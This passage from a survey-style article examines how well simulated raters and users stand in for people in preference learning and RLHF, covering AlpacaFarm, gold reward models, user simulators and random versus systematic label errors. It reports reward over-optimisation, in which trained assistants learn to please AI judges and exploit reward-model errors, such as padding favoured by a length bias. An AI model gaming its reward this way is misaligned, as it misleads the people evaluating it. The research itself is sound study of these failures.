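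This affects how we should read other offline results. In *Uni-RLHF*, IQL's scores for the running and hopping robots barely changed between oracle and crowd labels. The labels may have been equally good, or the scores may have depended mostly on the recordings.

The seven-recording comparison with people included only VOTP, so it doesn't show whether VOTP would rank the same against the eight rival methods the team tested. The team also compared VOTP with one rival on a physical robot arm, using a person's labels. VOTP lifted a banana in eight of ten tries and opened a drawer in seven, while the rival succeeded five times in each task. VOTP had also beaten this rival in every simulated task, so the order held, though ten tries is a small sample.

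### When the oracle is the worse teacher

People sometimes disagree with the true reward even when they can see it. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total. The paper attributes this to behaviour that earns a high reward but looks clumsy or indirect. B-Pref's framework would count these choices as mistakes, but unlike the Mistake rater's random errors, they would probably recur whenever a high-reward movement looked clumsy or indirect.

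The true reward can also leave out what a person would notice. In the mazes, the robot earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. If it doesn't reach the goal in either clip, both clips have the same total reward, and the oracle has no basis for choosing between them. A person can see that the robot is heading towards the goal in one clip and lying on its back in the other. Kim, Park and colleagues measured high rates of disagreement between people and the oracle in all their tasks, which they attribute to missing context of this kind.

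In such cases, human labels can produce a better agent than oracle labels. Agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than those trained on oracle labels in all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tried, although three of the margins were small. The largest margin was in Breakout, where the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with oracle labels. In three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for agents trained on oracle labels. Agents trained directly on the true reward, a hand-tuned formula with eight parts, succeeded 70% of the time. In one left turn, the agent trained on that formula hit the car in front, while the agent trained on crowd labels stopped and waited.

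Luu and colleagues had the same problem with a recording of a hopping robot. Even large numbers of oracle labels didn't help the existing methods, so the team used human labels in their main comparison for that recording. Results with oracle labels are therefore not always an upper bound on results with human labels.

### What carried over

The direct comparisons above are all between people and an oracle. None tests whether B-Pref's raters with human-like faults predict results with people better than an oracle does, which is the main reason to add the faults. *Residual Reward Models* comes closest, since it uses the Stochastic and Mistake raters as well as people. But the simulated raters judged a robot pressing a button and the people judged one opening a window, so their labels can't be compared. RIME has the same problem, because its human raters judged only backflips.

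Both of those methods beat PEBBLE with people, as they had in simulation. Large advantages like these seem to carry over. The ranking of the three training algorithms also carried over, both in the mazes and with the robot hand. The number of labels needed to reach a given standard in Metcalf's standing task did not carry over, and neither did the better choice of reward model between a plain network and a transformer.

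That last failure makes sense, because a reward model has to fit the way its rater judges, and people judge differently from an oracle. The training algorithm only receives the resulting rewards, so how algorithms rank should depend less on who gave the labels. But the choice of reward model still affects how well an algorithm does with human labels. TD3BC did better on crowd labels than on the oracle's when the reward model was a transformer, but 23 points worse when it was a plain network.

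## Can a language model stand in for human raters?

A language model can partly stand in for human raters. It predicts which of two short answers people will prefer about as well as another person does, and in one study raters built from language models ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did. Language models are much less convincing when they play the person talking to an assistant. One assistant trained with a typical simulated user improved a great deal in simulation but not at all with people.

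Essays and helpful answers have no true reward, so researchers simulate raters for text using a model that has already learned something about people's preferences. They either prompt a language model to compare answers or use a reward model trained on human choices.

### Thirteen prompts and some coin flips

The strongest evidence in favour comes from AlpacaFarm, the 2023 simulator by Dubois and colleagues. Its raters are 13 prompts for three OpenAI models: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for an older model, Davinci003. The prompts differ in their format, their worked examples and how many pairs of answers the model judges at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts include an instruction to favour long or short answers. When the raters supply training labels, AlpacaFarm replaces half of their choices with coin flips, which reverses a quarter of all labels.

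The team also paid crowdworkers to compare answers. Without the coin flips, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, about as often as another person did (66%). Neither figure is high, because people often disagree about which answer is better. The simulated raters also preferred the longer answer about as often as people did (64% and 62% of the time). The comparison may slightly favour the simulation, because the team had dropped one crowdworker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

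Dubois and colleagues then ran their training methods twice, once on simulated labels and once on human labels. Each trained model answered 805 instructions. Simulated raters compared the answers from models trained on simulated labels with Davinci003's, and people did the same for the models trained on human labels.

| Model | How it works | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
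| PPO | Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Writes 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest score | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Imitates high-scoring answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | Imitates 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | Imitates 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Imitates the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

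The paper's headline result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two orders. This measure compares ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The 0.98 covers ten systems: the six in the table and four that the team did not train (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA 7B). The two rankings differ by two swaps of adjacent systems. People ranked PPO above ChatGPT and SFT 10k above SFT 52k, and the simulated raters reversed both. Each swap adds 2 to Σd², so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/990, or 0.98.

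The four extra systems make this test easier than it sounds. GPT-4 was far ahead of everything else and LLaMA 7B was far behind, so almost any sensible rater would have placed those two correctly. Nobody trained the four systems on simulated labels, so they test the simulated raters only as graders. Ranks also don't show the size of a mistake. People put PPO 2 points ahead of ChatGPT, whereas the simulated raters put ChatGPT 15 points ahead, and this counts as one swap. If we add Davinci003, with a win rate of 50% by definition, the correlation falls to about 0.95, because people ranked PPO and Best-of-1024 above it and the simulated raters ranked both below.

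Among the six fine-tuned models alone, one pair is swapped, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Six models can come in 720 different orders, and only six of those would match the human order this well or better, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But six models are too few to show how good the match would be for other methods. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.55 to 0.99, using a standard approximation. Only four of the six models learned from preferences. Those four kept the same order, which would happen by luck one time in 24.

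Methods ranked next to each other also had similar win rates. In simulation, PPO led Best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The results are good evidence that simulated raters can separate strong methods from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that they can choose between two good ones. The experiment also could not have revealed a good method that the simulation wrongly rejected, because the team left two methods out of the human tests after they performed poorly during development.

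The table also allows a rough comparison of effect sizes. PPO improved on its starting point, SFT 10k, by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation but lowered the score by 6.4 points with people.

### The more accurate rater was the worse simulation

Judged by how often its individual labels agreed with people's, the best single GPT-4 prompt was a better stand-in than the 13 prompts together. It matched the human majority on 68% of pairs, compared with 66% for a person.

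Dubois and colleagues saw over-optimisation when they trained with human labels, and the 13 prompts with randomly flipped labels reproduced it. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, quality never fell, and Best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A researcher who relied on the single prompt because it was the more accurate rater would have chosen the wrong method and optimised it for too long.

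The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. When the team compared one choice with the majority of three others by the same kind of rater, the two differed 10% of the time for the GPT-4 prompt and 35% of the time for people. A reward model can learn a consistent rater's preferences closely from 10,000 pairs. Conflicting labels leave it with larger errors, which matter more when there are more answers to choose from. The highest-scoring of two answers is usually good, but the highest-scoring of a thousand often has a score that is far too high.

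The decline was mostly caused by the coin flips, which reversed some labels at random. In a follow-up test, the 13 prompts without coin flips produced no decline, while a single GPT-4 prompt with coin flips did. Dubois and colleagues had tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the smallest share that produced over-optimisation. Because they adjusted the simulation until it showed the effect, its match with people can't count as a prediction that the effect would occur, or of when. The simulated raters were also less consistent than people, differing from their own majority 43% of the time.

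Realistic faults had a price. People graded models that had learned from three kinds of labels, again by comparison with Davinci003:

| Model | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| PPO trained on human labels | 55% |
| PPO trained on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT 10k, the starting point | 44% |
| PPO trained on labels from 13 prompts with coin flips | 43% |

Training on the more faithful simulation produced a model that people liked no better than the one it started from, although the simulated graders had credited PPO with a ten-point gain from the same kind of training. The same 13 prompts had produced both the training labels and the grades, so PPO would score well for matching whatever preferences the labels contained. Dubois and colleagues recommend using the noisy raters to choose a training method, which a developer then applies to human labels. For training a model to use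 directly, they recommend a single consistent rater.

Not all of a method's settings transfer from simulated to human raters. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model had to be ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones (0.02 against 0.002). At least some of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards, since smaller rewards need a smaller penalty. If a quarter of the simulated labels are reversed at random, no answer can win more than 75% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model limits reward differences to ln 3, or about 1.1.

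Dubois and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their instructions were simple and needed only one reply, every model they trained began as LLaMA 7B, and their small group of crowdworkers may not represent people in general. The simulated raters also favoured answers generated by their own underlying model and whichever answer came first. The team shuffled the answers to cancel the order bias.

The most important assumption is that the rater is much stronger than the model in training. GPT-4 was far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but Dubois and colleagues say that this advantage disappears for anyone building a state-of-the-art model, since no stronger model is available to use as the rater.

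Simulated raters have also predicted the effect of changing how people rate. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed a screen that breaks two long answers into short claims and links corresponding claims. They first tried the idea on simulated raters. A language model scored whole answers or single claims for helpfulness, and the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality constant turned the scores into choices. Comparing claims made the choices more accurate, especially when the constant was low.

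The team then tested the screen on 160 people. Their agreement with the labels in an existing human dataset rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and the gain was larger among people who were unsure of their answers, consistent with the simulation. Each comparison also took people 18 seconds longer, which the simulation did not predict because its raters spend no time reading.

### A reward model in place of people

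The other way to simulate a rater for text is with a "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues did to study over-optimisation. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the set-up, explains that the gold model is normally much larger because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a small model trained to copy a large one has a similar problem.

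Convenience matters at least as much, since a gold model, unlike people, can score any answer at any point in training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives this as the reason nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used synthetic settings. It adds a test without a gold model that compares versions of the policy saved during training and converts their win rates into Elo scores. This test still doesn't use human preferences, because its reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled.

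Within the simulation, the set-up gives remarkably regular results. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve for picking the best of n answers on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. But they found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data.

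Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They proved that if the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain from preference training can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is how far the policy may move from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The ceiling therefore rises very slowly with more labels. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger K exposes the policy to the reward model's errors without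 raising the ceiling.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The square-root-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It also held with noisy labels, but the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gold model's scores, so the labels still favoured the better answer in every pair on average. The experiments don't cover a rater who consistently prefers the worse of two answers.

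Gao and colleagues worried that results with a gold model might not transfer because reward models correlate with one another. If the gold model and the models trained on its labels grew out of similar language models, they may misjudge the same answers, which would make the measured gap between score and quality smaller than the gap with people. Newer studies have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold model and the models that learn from it all belong to the Qwen3 family. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage it measured could come from preferences shared within that family rather than from human preference. It proposes testing whether the judgements of the gold model and its version before fine-tuning become more similar on answers from a heavily optimised policy.

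*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) instead averages the scores of two gold models. These scores correlate at 0.925 on reference answers, and the paper also reports agreement with judges from several model families. This makes a result less likely to depend on one gold model's quirks, though raters from different families can still share errors.

Simulated raters that label consistently have produced conflicting results. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with a gold model that never contradicted itself, while Dubois and colleagues saw none in AlpacaFarm with a consistent GPT-4 prompt. The difference may be how much each team optimised against its reward model. Larger reward models withstand more optimisation before quality falls, and AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion parameters and chose from at most 1,024 answers per question. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* likewise found no decline when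 it picked the best of up to 256 answers, and moved its test to reinforcement learning. A simulation that shows no over-optimisation may have stopped too early. Of these studies, only AlpacaFarm also used human labels to measure how quality changes with optimisation, so the gold-model results can't show how soon quality would start to fall with human raters.

### When the model has to play the user

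Assistants now hold long conversations and carry out tasks along the way, so choosing between two finished answers covers only part of what people do with an assistant. A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of the conversation and sometimes also grades it. Researchers usually make one by telling a general-purpose model to act as a user with a certain goal.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. People and simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same agent.

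The study gives each simulator a similarity score from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four parts compare behaviour: style, how much information the user gives per message, how the user deals with uncertainty, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares ratings after the conversation. The study scores each behaviour by the overlap between the simulator's rate and people's, which is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two. For example, 49.0% of messages from the simulator built on GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the overlap is 2 × 15.3/64.3, or 48%.

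The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7. Simulators wrote longer and more uniform messages, offered more details at once and rarely got angry. Someone returning a purchase may give only a first name, while a simulator supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

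Simulators also generally gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. People's judgments of success differed far more from the results of τ-bench's automatic check. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The check may still be right in some of these cases, since a customer can't see whether the agent updated the shop's database correctly.

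When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one simulator's prompt to make it behave more like a person, its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some habits became more like people's and others less. Their human baseline also has a weakness, since the participants were playing a role too. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that, unlike a real customer, a simulated user can't decide against the goal it has been given, and criticises earlier studies for comparing simulators with role-players.

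*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) avoided role-playing by starting from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and gave the goals to 24 simulators. A language model described how each user had behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. If a simulator covers the variety of real users, its conversations should fall into the groups in the same proportions as the real ones.

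None of the simulators came close to matching real users. On a measure of divergence where 0 means identical proportions, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while the best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.411. The best simulator on writing had been trained on WildChat itself, which may have given it an advantage. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did better than the 70-billion one on both tasks.

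Most simulators also behaved alike, so agreement between them is weak evidence about real users. Mehri and colleagues got closer to real behaviour by mixing simulators that covered different kinds of users. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reduced the gap on the same coding conversations by giving simulators traits drawn from real users. Ready-made personas from a public collection did not help, because the simulated users still behaved alike.

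Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, give one reason for this sameness. Asked to comment on a Reddit post about politics, a model agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time, while real people also mocked the poster or explained how Reddit's voting distorts opinion. One model's text was highly predictable to another model, much more so than human text was. Wu and Khatua also ran the same training algorithm separately on 10,000 model-written replies and about 10,000 human ones. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the human ones, so a developer who had tested only on synthetic replies would have thought the algorithm worked.

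A simulator can also get the average right but respond to the wrong things. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at WildChat conversations where the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes disputed a claim its own character had just made. In a test of whether an assistant gives in to social pressure, such a simulator would apply pressure mostly when the assistant is wrong.

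Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude came much closer to real users' reactions, although they objected too often overall. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real coding sessions with simulated ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judges saw only one pair at a time, so a simulator can pass this test by making each conversation plausible, even if it never imitates most kinds of users.

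### Training with a simulated user

Unrealistic behaviour would matter less if assistants learned the same things from it as from realistic behaviour. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant, each with a different user simulator. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was the model prompted to act as a user. Another was the model after it had been trained to imitate the human side of WildChat conversations. The simulators only conversed with the assistant. Two other language models graded the conversations, and their average score was the reward.

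Then 283 people worked with the assistants on blog posts, stories and personal statements. Each person chatted with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The scores in the middle columns come from the AI judges and run from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | People's win rate over the untrained assistant |
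|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in the setting it had trained in, but people showed no clear preference between it and the untrained assistant (the 95% interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). People did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one, and they chose it over the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time. The role-playing user gave the two trained assistants almost identical scores, so a test with that simulator would not have detected that preference.

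The third column suggests that the simulated user wasn't the only problem. Even with the fine-tuned user, the first trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, a gain that people did not see. It had been trained to maximise the same judges' scores, so it had probably learned to please them as well.

The human study included only the simplest role-playing simulated user, which was also the weakest. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and graded by other language models, the assistant trained with this user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Adding real opening messages and a choice of personalities raised this to 61.3%, and the fine-tuned user raised it to 68.4%. A larger fine-tuned user reached 75.0%. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement, possibly because a better general-purpose model writes more fluently but not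 more like a user.

Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict this, because simulators specially trained to act like people were among the worst in their study. UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat, scored only 62.0, whereas Mehri and colleagues ranked it first on writing. The tasks probably explain the difference. τ-bench gives the user a detailed role with names, dates and conditions, and Zhou and colleagues blame the specialised models' low scores on trouble following such instructions. An open-ended conversation about a piece of writing involves far fewer instructions.

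### Why the verdicts of 2023 and 2026 differ

AlpacaFarm concluded that simulation works, but most of the 2026 studies warn against trusting it. The conclusions differ because the later studies gave language models a harder task and measured success differently, not because the models became worse raters.

A simulated rater only has to choose between two given answers, while a simulated user has to decide what to ask, what to leave out, when to complain and when to give up. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) shows that one simulator of people who search by conversation was much better at judging results than at acting as a user. When it judged search results, it ranked twelve search systems in nearly the same order as assessors at NIST, the US standards agency. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 when they agree on half, was 0.66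 on one year's data and 0.91 on each of the next two. When the simulator wrote the user's messages, they averaged 37.5 words, against 12.8 for real users, and its searches almost never found the passages that real users' searches found.

The unrealistic messages made search look better than it was. On 57% of the turns where real users found nothing relevant, a prompted simulator found something. A classifier could tell simulated users from real ones with every prompt that Zerhoudi and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages prevented this and removed most of the overestimate. The judging was also less reliable when systems were similar. Among the six closest in quality, agreement in the first year's data fell to 0.33, low enough to be chance. AlpacaFarm may have the same weakness, but it included too few models to reveal it.

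The rest of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. An easy simulated user who raises every agent's success rate by 14 points doesn't change how the agents rank. AlpacaFarm measured only ranking, and would have looked much worse if it had tested whether people like the output of models trained on simulated labels. The model trained with its standard simulated raters won 43% of comparisons, while the same model before that training won 44%. Suh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the role-playing user and also found no gain. Each study did find another simulator that produced a gain. In AlpacaFarm, in 2023, it was a single consistent GPT-4 prompt, and in Suh and colleagues' study, in 2026, it was a simulated user fine-tuned on human messages.

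Errors also build up over a conversation. A wrong label in AlpacaFarm affects one training pair, whereas an unrealistic reply from a simulated user changes everything that follows it, so the assistant is trained on situations that real users seldom create. When Suh and colleagues paired their assistants with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as the conversation went on.

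The 2026 results therefore don't refute AlpacaFarm's claim about method rankings. Zhou and colleagues had people use only one agent, so there was no ranking to compare, and Suh and colleagues changed the simulator but not the training method. To extend AlpacaFarm's result to conversation, someone would have to train models with several methods, once with simulated users and once with real ones, and compare the two rankings.

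## Does it matter whether rater errors are random or systematic?

It matters a great deal. With enough labels, a model can learn the right preferences from a rater who errs at random on 30% of pairs, but adding labels doesn't correct a systematic error. Training can also make systematic errors more common, because it rewards the model for producing outputs that raters wrongly prefer.

Most simulations nevertheless use random errors, as AlpacaFarm does with its coin flips and B-Pref with its Mistake rater. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also swaps the labels on a fixed share of pairs, chosen uniformly at random, to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory".

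### Random errors shrink a preference

Suppose a rater prefers A to B with probability P, and then reverses the choice by accident with probability ε. The final label favours A if the rater preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The chance Q of a label for A is therefore

Q = P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

Q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

The slips pull Q towards one half, but Q stays on the same side of one half as P whenever ε is below one half. For the two summaries with rewards of 2 and 1, P is 73%. If 20% of labels flip, Q is 64%, so most labels still favour the better summary. At ε = 0.5 each label is equally likely to favour either summary, and above that most labels favour the worse one.

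Anyone who knows ε can recover P by computing (Q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of this correction for DPO, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives one for reward models.

The correction also magnifies sampling noise, because it divides by a small number. With an error rate of ε, detecting a slight preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without errors, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. This is the main reason random errors did so much harm in B-Pref and RIME, where an agent learns from a limited number of labels and usually gets only one for each pair. A neural network can also memorise individual wrong labels.

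How much this matters in practice depends on the real error rate, and estimates differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used human preference dataset. An error rate that high would require about 20 times as many labels.

Large datasets can absorb a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of its training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 72% with three quarters random and 53% with all random. A random label is still right about half the time, so most labels were still correct even when three quarters were random.

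The plain Bradley–Terry formula preserves the order only of pairs that raters compare directly. Suppose A's reward is 6 above C's, B's is 4 above C's, and D's is halfway between B's and C's. Raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. If 10% of labels flip at random, raters appear to prefer the better option at most 90% of the time, so the formula puts A only 2.2 above C. It puts B 1.4 above D and D 1.4 above C, which puts B 2.8 above C. The reward model would then rank B above A, however many labels raters provided. A formula that allows for random errors avoids this. Christiano and colleagues used such a formula, assuming that people sometimes answer at random.

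### More labels make a biased ranking more certain

Now suppose the rater never slips but likes long answers. Answer A has 100 words and a true reward of 2. Answer B has 300 words, most of them padding, and a true reward of 1.5. The rater adds a bonus of 0.5 for every hundred words, so it scores A at 2.5 and B at 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this bonus raises the chance that the rater picks B from 38% to 62%.

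The table compares this rater with an unbiased one who reverses 30% of choices at random. It shows the chance that most of the labels favour A, the better answer.

| Labels on this pair | 30% random slips | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 101 | 84% | Under 1% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Practically 0 |

Like the rater that favours padding in the earlier example, this rater could still agree with the true reward on most pairs, because the bonus reverses a pair's order only when it is larger than the difference in quality.

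A bias that applies equally to everything is harmless, because comparisons cancel it out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that shifting ratings systematically up or down made hardly any difference to its reward models. A bias matters when it favours some kinds of output over others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such biases: longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer fluent answers that are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained strain may change what raters reward, so fatigue may cause systematic errors as well as random slips.

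Real raters seem to make both kinds of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people in the PRISM dataset gave identical content ratings that spanned the entire scale, which looks like noise. It also warns that the order in which raters see answers can distort their ratings.

Simulating a systematic bias is no harder than simulating random errors. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased rater uses the same weights plus a bias of strength μ in a random direction. The larger μ is, the more often the rater disagrees with the true reward. Choosing the direction of the bias is harder. A bias towards length would reward padding and a bias towards confidence would reward bluffing, so a training method could pass a test with one bias and fail a test with the other.

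### Errors that cluster on certain pairs

Many human errors probably fall between these two cases. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the chance of an error differs from pair to pair. Almost everyone sees which answer is better when one ignores an explicit instruction, but labels vary much more when one answer is more practical and the other more sympathetic.

The formula for random flips still works when ε differs between pairs, provided it stays below one half on every pair, which isn't guaranteed. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The workers' agreement with the reference answers ranged from 9% to 100%. Guessing would give far more than 9%, though these were yes-or-no labels rather than preferences, and some workers may have judged only a few comments.

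Li, Kethireddy and Das tested errors that cluster in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They describe a rater's errors with a function N, the probability of reversing the correct label given certain features of the two clips. If N is constant, the errors are random flips. Otherwise they call the errors feature-dependent, and they defined several types:

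| Type | Where the wrong labels fall |
|---|---|
| Similarity | On clips that resemble each other, either in their raw data or after a neural network has compressed them |
| Magnitude | On clips that differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, because strong forces can make a movement look unstable |
| Margin | On clips that the current reward model scores almost equally |
| Hybrid | On pairs that rank high on a mixture of margin and one of the other two |

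They also built an adversarial type to slip past the filter in RIME, the algorithm that discards or reverses suspect labels. They then trained agents with RIME on three simulated-robot tasks from the DMControl suite, at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs of each combination. These are some of the average returns at 30%:

| Type of error | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
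| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similarity (raw data) | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Hybrid of similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Hybrid of magnitude and margin | 338 | 403 | 130 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all eight types of clustered error did more harm than random errors at this rate. On Walker, only two of the eight did. Across the three tasks and four error rates, clustered errors were worse in 65 of 96 comparisons. Returns varied a lot between runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but the drop from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is too large to be. Walker's better result with margin errors could also be due to chance, but its result with magnitude errors is less likely to be.

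Two clustered types of error had very different effects on Button Press, a robot-arm task. With 40% of labels wrong, the return was 1,238 with random errors, 2,907 with magnitude errors and 68 with margin errors. Li and colleagues suggest that magnitude errors are easy to filter because they share an obvious feature, a large difference in force. Margin errors are probably hard to filter because RIME flags labels that contradict the reward model's confident predictions, and the model makes no confident predictions on these pairs.

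Errors on clips that are close in true quality should do little harm, because the wrong choice is almost as good as the right one. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found something similar with language models. The version of their method that best predicted which of two answers was better did not produce the best answers. They explain that a model can gain accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones, which matter more for what it writes. But a reward model that is still learning may score two clips equally when one is much better, and a margin error on that pair is harmful.

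#### The ranking of algorithms can change

Li and colleagues also trained PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which have no filter for wrong labels. RUNE encourages the agent to explore where its reward model is unsure, and SURF uses its reward model to label extra pairs. These are the returns on HalfCheetah with 30% of labels wrong:

| Algorithm | Random errors | Margin errors |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 473 | 182 |
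| PEBBLE | 466 | 322 |
| RUNE | 456 | 413 |
| SURF | 201 | 213 |

RIME performs as well as the best methods with random errors, but only as well as the weakest with margin errors. A researcher who tested only random errors would have had no reason to prefer RUNE.

Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four algorithms in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME does better in their tables of final returns. Across the seven clustered types that all four algorithms faced, with 28 cases per task, it finished first in 4 cases on HalfCheetah, 15 on Walker and 20 on Quadruped, compared with 7 expected by chance. So the filter often helped on two of the tasks and mostly failed on the third.

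Nobody has checked these types of error against people, and Li and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The margin type is especially doubtful as a model of a person, because it depends on the reward model's current scores, which a person never sees. For each task and error rate, they also chose the mixture for the magnitude hybrid after trying several, which may make it look more harmful than a mixture fixed in advance. The experiment does show that an overall error rate is a poor predictor of how well an algorithm will perform. When Li and colleagues gave RIME the type and rate of the errors, so that it could ignore the labels most likely to be wrong, it did consistently better on Walker with similarity errors.

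### Training moves the outputs towards the errors

So far we have considered the rater's mistakes on a fixed set of pairs. But preference training changes what the model produces, which changes how often those mistakes matter.

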